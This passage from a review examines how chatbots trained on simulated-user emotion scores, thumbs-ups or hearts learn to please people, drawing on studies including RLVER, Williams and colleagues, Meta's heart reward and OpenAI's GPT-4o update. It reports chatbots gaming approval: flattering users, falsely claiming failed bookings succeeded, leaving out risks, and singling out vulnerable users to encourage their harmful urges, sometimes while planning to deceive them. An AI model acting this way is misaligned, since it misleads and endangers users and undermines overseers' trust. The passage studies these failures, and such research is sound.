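If the customer starts at 50 and four replies change her score by +8, +6, −3 and +9, she ends at 70 and the chatbot gets 0.70. Using only the final score avoids rewarding a chatbot just for keeping people talking, which adding up ratings minute by minute can do. But it ignores how the customer felt along the way, so a chatbot that drives her down to 20 before bringing her back to 70 also gets 0.70.

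### What the chatbot learned

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. They trained it on 500 scenarios in which users wanted emotional support and tested it on 100 others. They also tested it on ordinary chat, which wasn't part of the training. These are some of the scores, with two leading commercial models of the time for comparison:

| Model | Emotional support | Ordinary chat |
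|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| After training, replying directly | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| After training, reasoning before each reply | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

With the best version, 42% of support conversations ended with the user at the top of the scale, up from 2%, and 9% ended with the user below 10, down from 76%. Its scores on tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions changed by less than two points.

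Training raised the chatbot's score by 66 points in emotional support but by only 24 in ordinary chat, where all five commercial models in the comparison did better. Some of what the chatbot learned therefore seems specific to the kind of story it was trained on.

The researchers rated the style of each version of the chatbot on a scale from −5, for replies aimed at solving the problem, to +5, for replies aimed at empathy. The chatbot's score rose from −4.5 to about +4. It gave more praise and more often put the user's unspoken feelings into words, but it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy.

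The simulator's own instructions may explain much of this change. They tell the simulated user to seek emotional satisfaction through talking, and the model that writes the background stories to put the hidden intention ahead of specific advice. A chatbot that consoles such users will do well largely because of how the simulator is set up. An energy customer who writes about an unpaid bill, however, may prefer a payment plan to consolation.

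### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The term "verifiable rewards" comes from work on mathematics and programming, where a program compares the model's answer with the known solution or runs its code. Wang and colleagues consider their emotion score verifiable because each change follows from written reasoning about the persona, the conversation and the user's goals. They contrast this with ordinary reward models, which produce scores without reasons and which agents often learn to exploit during long training.

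A simulator's scores are more accurately called "inspectable" than "verifiable". Written reasons make its faults easier to find, but its scores can't be checked against a right answer the way a solution to a mathematics problem can. If the simulator adds six points for a kind sentence, no separate fact about the fictional user could show that it should have added two. Getting six points again on a second run would show only that the simulator is consistent.

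*Sentient Agent as a Judge*, which covers 18 models, reports that SAGE's scores correlate strongly with ratings of the empathy in individual replies and with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understood and accepted someone feels in a relationship such as therapy. This is the paper's best argument for a link with real people. It would be good evidence if people had talked to the chatbots and then filled in the questionnaire about their own experience, but Wang and colleagues don't state who filled it in when they report the correlation. The paper's conclusion describes agreement with the user's internal thoughts and with evaluations of the conversation. The simulator writes those thoughts itself, so agreement with them shows that its scores are consistent with its own text.

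RLVER's main results include no human judgments. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, was the default simulated user in both training and testing. In a further comparison, a language model also rated five skills, such as insight and depth of empathy. The score of 79.2 therefore measures how well the chatbot satisfies characters played by DeepSeek-V3, in stories that weren't used in its training.

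Those new stories use the same eight hidden intentions as the training stories. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes she did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. Agreeing should raise her score whether or not she was at fault, because the simulator scores each reply by how well it fits her intention. In another 132 scenarios, the user instead wants help reflecting on the incident or a critical analysis of what went wrong. The training therefore rewards the chatbot for working out which users want agreement and giving it to them, rather than for agreeing with everybody.

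### Changing the user's instructions

Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulated user, which revealed less about itself and responded well only when the chatbot addressed its actual goal. The standard user often accepted general encouragement. When the researchers tried out a range of supportive replies, the standard user's mood improved after 52% of them and the strict user's after 33%. They trained and tested chatbots with both versions:

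| Chatbot | Score with the standard user | Score with the strict user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, with reasoning | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Strict training, with reasoning | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard training, no reasoning | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict training, no reasoning | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The best chatbot's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 because the researchers changed the simulator's instructions. The experiment doesn't show which version of the simulator is closer to a real customer, so neither score is an estimate of how people would feel.

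The ranking of the chatbots was more stable than their scores. The same chatbots came first and last with both versions of the simulated user, but the middle two swapped places. A company might therefore trust a simulator to distinguish a very good chatbot from a very bad one before trusting it to measure how good either is. However, both versions ran on DeepSeek-V3, and a different model might have changed the ranking further.

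Training with the strict user gave worse results even when the chatbot was tested with the strict user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak chatbot rarely pleased the strict user, so it got too little positive feedback to learn from. This gives developers a reason to choose lenient simulated users, but if warm words are enough to satisfy those users, their feedback doesn't measure the chatbot's honesty.

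### Emotion together with task success

A second group, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), combined the simulated user's emotion with an outcome that is easier to check. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* describes their system, LUSTER, which is built for conversations in which the user wants to get something specific done. One of the researchers, Milica Gašić, had also worked on the 2016 telephone service for restaurants in Cambridge.

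At each turn, LUSTER labels the user's emotion with one of seven categories, such as satisfied, dissatisfied or abusive. It then searches a database, decides what to do, picks a tone, such as apologetic or enthusiastic, and writes its reply. During training, it first learns to imitate human operators and then uses reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the whole conversation completes the user's task, and the other on the user's emotion after each reply.

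To compute the emotion reward, LUSTER writes several alternative replies at the same point in the conversation. The simulated user reacts to each one, and the reaction counts as $m=+1$ if the emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward for reply $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{m_i-\bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

where $\bar m$ is the average across the alternatives and $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation. If three of four replies leave an angry customer angry and one calms her to neutral, the values of $m$ are −1, −1, −1 and 0. The calming reply gets a reward of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58. If all four replies lead to the same emotion, LUSTER discards them.

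This comparison judges the chatbot on what its reply changed rather than on the mood in which the customer arrived. It is easy with a simulator but would be hard with real customers, since nobody can send the same person four different replies and see how she reacts to each.

Feng and colleagues report that adding emotion signals improved task success and sentiment ratings overall, with mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. They also had people evaluate the system. In the logs of those conversations, the training mainly changed how the system repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and ended conversations. They deliberately limit "emotion" to a set of coarse labels. Their claim is more modest than RLVER's and better supported, because it doesn't rely only on simulated users, although the emotion reward itself still relies only on them.

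### Training for a thumbs-up

Neither of these experiments was looking for ways in which a chatbot might please a user by harming her. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, designed simulated users for this purpose. They wrote four kinds of situation in which the reply that earns approval differs from the reply that helps:

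| Situation | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | has a harmful urge and approves of support for it | to encourage the urge |
| Help with a booking | can't see that the booking tool has failed | to claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a decision | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the risks |
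| Political questions | reveals an opinion in the question | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The situations had 128,000 different openings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and language models also played the users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations and the simulated users rated them. The researchers then trained the chatbot to make the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with the new version.

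Before this training, the chatbot's behavior was almost entirely acceptable, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The researchers found the same pattern in several models from another family, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The booking task is an example of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe. A chatbot that honestly reports the error gets a worse rating than one that claims the booking went through.

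In all four situations, the users' satisfaction rose during training. A researcher who had measured only satisfaction, as RLVER's main test does, would have reported an improvement. Williams and colleagues found the harm because they also checked other outcomes, such as whether the chatbot admitted the booking error or whether the user then did the harmful thing.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

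Most people in a therapy-style conversation probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. Vulnerable users had background notes implying that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The other users had notes implying that they made their own decisions, and they gave good ratings to sound advice.

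The chatbot learned to single out vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of all users. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers got the same result when the groups differed in other ways, so it didn't depend on notes that described the vulnerable users as gullible.

A simple calculation shows why training favors this behavior. Suppose users give a thumbs-up 90% of the time when they get the kind of reply they like and 10% of the time when they don't. With 2% vulnerable users, the three possible policies get these overall rates:

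- Sound advice for everyone: $0.98\times0.90+0.02\times0.10=88.4\%$
- Harmful encouragement for everyone: $0.98\times0.10+0.02\times0.90=11.6\%$
- Each group gets what it likes: $90\%$

The third policy does best, but only by 1.6 percentage points over the first. A company tracking its overall thumbs-up rate would hardly notice the change, and an audit of 50 randomly chosen conversations would include one vulnerable user on average.

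Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference from the scores before training, probably because the benchmarks contain nothing that resembles those users.

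### Filters and safety training

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. The harmful behavior hardly decreased, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The models scored better on the public benchmarks, however, so a developer might have concluded that the safety data had worked.

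The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried several versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and it had some unwelcome effects. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

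In the therapy-style and political conversations, the filter could recognize most of the harmful replies and removed a large share of the data, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed the filter. This is a problem for any company that hopes to train on real thumbs-ups and delete the bad examples, because the remaining examples can also teach the chatbot harmful behavior.

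The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes planned to deceive the user for her own good. The researchers acknowledge that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply. Even so, a company would be unwise to accept a caring explanation as evidence of good advice.

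### Warmth without an emotion reward

The harmful chatbots in these experiments were rewarded for pleasing people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that accuracy can fall even without such a reward. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

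The test questions had known answers and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the message contained | Extra errors from warmth training |
|---|---|
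| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Expressions of sadness made a significant difference to the size of the effect, but expressions of anger or happiness did not. Warm models did worst on messages that combined sadness with a wrong belief. A worried energy customer may well send such a message, for example by writing that she feels awful about her bill and thinks there is no fee for paying late.

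Reports of this experiment sometimes give figures that don't match these averages. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), gives 10 to 30% more mistakes. For example, if an error rate rises from 10% to 16%, the increase is six percentage points but 60% more mistakes, which is close to the average relative increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

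Any additional training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused most of the damage, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, produced a smaller and less consistent effect.

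An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), had a more definite title. The published title's "can" is better, because the researchers tested a few ways of producing warmth and don't claim that every method has the same effect. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on replies from skilled therapists, who know how to disagree kindly.

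The experiment also makes one of RLVER's results less reassuring. Wang and colleagues showed that their chatbot kept its scores in mathematics and programming. But the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues also kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they still made more mistakes when a sad user asked a question. RLVER's chatbot might not have this fault, because it was trained differently, but its mathematics and programming scores can't rule it out.

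### What each design can support

These experiments differ most usefully in what the researchers measured apart from the quality they were training for:

| Experiment | What the training favored | Main separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a high final emotion score | mathematics, programming and a language model's ratings of skill |
| Feng and colleagues | better emotion after each reply, and task success | evaluation by people |
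| Williams and colleagues | a thumbs-up | lies, encouragement of harm and the user's later actions |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | imitation of warm replies | correct answers to factual questions |

An unrealistic simulated user weakens some conclusions more than others. Williams and colleagues can show that a reward can favor manipulation even if users like their simulated ones are rare, as long as such users plausibly exist. They make this argument themselves, and concede that their users don't represent people in general and that the advice task in particular is unrealistic. Wang and colleagues would need simulated users who react as most people do in order to show that a chatbot makes people feel better.

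The manipulation experiment can't predict how often a deployed chatbot would manipulate anyone, because Williams and colleagues chose the instructions that made some users exploitable, and a language model wrote background notes that set those users apart. Real messages may contain fainter clues about who is exploitable. The researchers didn't test real users because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and programming questions.

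In a simulation, the researcher knows every fact, including those the user can't see. The energy company could therefore tell a simulated user about the failed booking or the late fee before asking for a final rating. But this wouldn't show whether the simulated user's relief resembles a real customer's.

The company needs customers to check the simulator's scores. It could interview 200 people who have used two chatbots and see whether the simulator gives a higher score to the one they prefer. One chatbot should be trained on the simulator's scores, because training is likely to produce replies that the simulator overrates, as happened with the thumbs-up estimator and the flattering chatbot.

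## Observation of deployed systems trained on user signals

A company with millions of users can record what real people click, how long they stay and which replies they mark with a heart or a thumbs-up, at almost no cost, so it doesn't need simulated users. Several companies have trained their products on such signals, and researchers inside and outside those companies have published some of the results. Real users, unlike simulated ones, don't come with a written story, so researchers need another way to learn what they wanted or felt.

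Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees next, have relied on these signals for longer than chatbots have.

### What people click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking picks the tweets people want to see (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user and hid them until the survey. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then judged all of these tweets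 in random order.

These are some of the differences between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People said they wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, but its political tweets less. In its own randomized experiments, Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for political tweets at least, time spent and stated preferences conflicted.

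Milli and colleagues found that readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety after reading tweets chosen by the algorithm. The researchers had expected more happiness but less of the other three, because platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back. Engagement seems to have tracked how strongly people felt rather than how good they felt, which is a serious fault in a proxy for well-being.

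The researchers then ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted and kept each person's top ten. This list made readers less angry, sad and anxious and somewhat happier than the algorithm's list did. It also contained less political hostility, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. Asking people what they want therefore gives a different reward that has its own fault. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and half of those had been picked for engagement.

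Each participant judged both sets of tweets, so differences between people can't explain the results. The comparison is good evidence of what the algorithm selected and how readers felt just after reading each tweet, but not of how months of such tweets affect people. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political groups over up to three months.

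### How a long session can mean two different things

A company could misread engagement even if it cared only about its users' happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

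Their model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 2 plans ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. System 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. The model has four quantities:

- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
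- $p$ is the probability that an item grips system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

The expected session length $T$ and the expected net benefit to the user $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wanted. The second covers the items watched after the user would have liked to stop, each of which loses the user $W$ and provides no benefit. If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ is negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and stays away altogether.

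With $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$, the model gives these results:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length would count both the second and third rows as successes, although users gain in one and lose in the other. If it keeps making the content harder to stop watching, sessions grow to ten items, where the net benefit is zero. After that, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

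Surveys can help the company work out which case it is in. It could ask people how long they had meant to stay, which in the third row is five items, not nine. It could also ask how satisfied they were and compare sessions of different lengths. Beyond a certain length, satisfaction rises with session length if $q$ is larger than $p$ and falls if $p$ is larger. The company could also test this without a survey by suggesting a break. Users who are still interested mostly carry on, while those who are hooked tend to leave.

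The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often. It also assumes that the part of a person that plans ahead is always right about what is good for them. Engagement with chatbots is ambiguous in the same way, since an energy customer who chats for an hour may be getting thorough help or may be too anxious to stop.

### Predicting answers for people nobody asked

Most users never fill in a survey, so platforms predict what they would have said. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". It has trained a model on these ratings to predict how everyone else would have rated what they watched. If a viewer watches two videos for ten minutes each, and the predicted chance of a high rating is 80% for the first and 30% for the second, the expected valued watchtime is eight minutes for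 the first and three for the second.

YouTube is doing semi-supervised reinforcement learning at very large scale, with labels only for the surveyed viewings. Its problem is easier than the one Finn and colleagues posed in 2016, because the surveys are spread through ordinary use instead of confined to a laboratory. The company can keep surveying users about whatever it currently recommends, so its model need not go out of date.

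As with the energy company's follow-up calls, though, the people who answer are not a random sample. Suppose half of all viewing happens on televisions and half on phones. On televisions 1% of viewers answer and 80% of those are satisfied, while on phones 4% answer and 60% of those are satisfied. A simple average of the answers gives 64%. Counting each television answer four times gives 70%, which is correct as long as the people who answer on each device are typical of that device. But if dissatisfied television viewers switch off without answering, weighting by device can't correct for their missing answers. Researchers call this response rate bias, and *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier work on removing it from estimates of satisfaction.

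The meaning of a signal also depends on the device someone uses. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a YouTube director named Beaupré said that time spent may be more informative on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where pressing the button is easier. His team also took care not to count disabled comments on a video as a lack of engagement. The theory of monitored decision processes likewise distinguishes a reward of zero from an unobserved reward.

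The blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by YouTube vice president of engineering Cristos Goodrow, lists clicks, views, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes among the useful signals. The Mozilla Foundation disputes the company's claim that it optimizes for satisfaction and time well spent. It argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers. The list of signals doesn't show who is right, because what the system optimizes for depends on how much weight each signal gets.

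Other companies also have too few survey answers. *Surveys Without Questions* (Sinha, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a method developed at Adobe that uses no survey data for training and instead derives a proxy rating for every customer from their clicks on a company's website. The proxy ratings matched real survey answers reasonably well and predicted purchases better than customers' own ratings did. That makes them useful to a seller, but a customer may buy something without being satisfied.

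More recently, researchers have tried to predict satisfaction with the AI-written summaries that search engines show above their results. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses interaction logs and explicit satisfaction scores from real users. Some of the data comes from a purpose-designed study and some from a search company. With both, researchers could test whether a model that works on volunteers also works on ordinary users.

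*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. The participants saw "much unrealized potential" in signals other than engagement, for both society and the companies, but said the quantity and quality of the data were serious barriers.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Labels were even scarcer for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, but they do so for only about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to earn more of these hearts.

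The study used reactions from real users because paid annotators, the usual alternative, follow written guidelines and may not share the goals and tastes of the people who use the product. It treats a heart as a practical proxy for satisfaction, not a direct measure. Hearts were chosen partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot one to two weeks later. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may both give hearts and come back.

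The researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Given a conversation and a reply, the model predicts the probability of a heart. They first tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly for hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced among real users.

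They then trained three new versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Meta assigned users to the versions at random and tested each on at least a million prompts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
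| Unsafe replies to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Because Meta assigned the versions at random, it's reasonable to conclude that the training caused the larger gain. The smaller gain is less certain. Han and colleagues give it an error range of under 1% to about 19%, but they calculated this as though every prompt came from a different person. Prompts from the same user are not independent, so the real range is probably wider.

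In Han and colleagues' study, the version with 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and both versions trained for hearts gave more unsafe replies than the baseline. They still write that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

The chatbot learned to say "bye" more often because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation that went well. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This should worry an energy company, because a chatbot that doesn't ask whether the customer can afford the new payment date is less likely to find out that she can't.

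Otherwise the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where users' feelings matter a great deal and hearts were the researchers' only measure of them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

The reward model predicted hearts before training, and the versions it scored higher did receive more of them. But hearts may not measure whether users benefit. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the more popular versions felt better or stayed longer, although they name retention and trust as signals to explore next. They suggest using the reward model to block the release of any version likely to earn fewer hearts, together with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. That seems safer than using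 it for training, because a version that wasn't trained for hearts has had less opportunity to learn how to attract them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

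The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to include this reward, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably made the shift worse, because that feedback sometimes favors agreeable replies. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations also seems to have contributed to the sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

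Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests showed no problems, and a small group of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's case is evidence that a product can do well with users while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused the behavior. To measure that reward's contribution, OpenAI would have to compare a version trained with every change to one trained with every change except the thumbs reward. It doesn't report such a comparison, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Meta's experiment is more informative about cause because only the weight on hearts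 differed. Williams and colleagues also showed with simulated users that training on approval alone can produce similar behavior.

Users' approval was also the only evidence of how the update affected them. OpenAI doesn't report following up days later to ask whether an impulsive decision had turned out well.

OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when users' ratings look good, and to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give hands-on testing more weight. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

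Waiting longer would help when a user regrets an angry message the next morning. It would help less when a user still believes something false that the chatbot told her, because she has no reason to become dissatisfied.

### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has data on this difference. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. They call these three effects disempowerment. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

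Claude itself classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without researchers reading them individually. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreeing.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The chatbot usually contributed by agreeing with what the user already thought. In some cases it confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, and the user built on each confirmation. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of problem appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

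The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

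To see how users rated such conversations, they classified over 500,000 others in which people had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The ratings went in different directions:

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-ups compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects | higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgment or taken an action against their values | much lower |

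The third group often expressed regret in the conversation, so those users knew something had gone wrong. Most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. Thumbs ratings therefore seem to reveal harm that people notice, but they are higher than usual when the harm goes unnoticed.

These ratings don't show that the misleading replies caused the approval. The researchers can't tell how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, and each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation. People looking for validation may also give higher ratings in general. The pattern was consistent across topics, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people rate conversations about personal matters more highly. But people who choose to rate may differ from those who don't.

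Because Anthropic doesn't train only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the researchers also tested a reward model that the company had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the model sometimes scored those answers above the alternatives. The prompts aren't typical of real use, but the result suggests that including honesty as a criterion in the training data doesn't fully remove the problem.

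Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to these models, because it happened over several months and the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. For instance, as chatbots make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will complain about those mistakes, so emotional conversations will make up a larger share of the ratings.

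### Combining a trial with usage data

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, combines logs, which record what people do with a chatbot, with a randomized trial, which can show how using it affects them. The researchers ran an automated search for emotional cues in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw the chatbot. They also randomly assigned close to 1,000 people to use ChatGPT in different ways for 28 days and measured how their emotional well-being changed.

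Unlike most studies of deployed chatbots, the trial measured people's well-being over several weeks instead of their reaction to one reply. The energy company would want a similar measure, although a month is a long time to wait for a reward. Speaking to the chatbot had no simple good or bad effect, and the results depended partly on how people felt at the start and how much they used it.

Random assignment allows a causal conclusion about the features the researchers assigned, such as voice, but not about the amount of use if participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer, or longer use may make them lonelier, and a correlation between the two fits either explanation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of use, and participants might not comply.

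In the usage data, a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. If the heaviest 1% of users are the ones at risk, a trial of 1,000 typical users would include about ten of them, and even a large effect on those ten would barely change the average. To learn how its chatbot affects such people, a company would have to recruit them specifically, and they may be the users least willing to be told to talk to it less.
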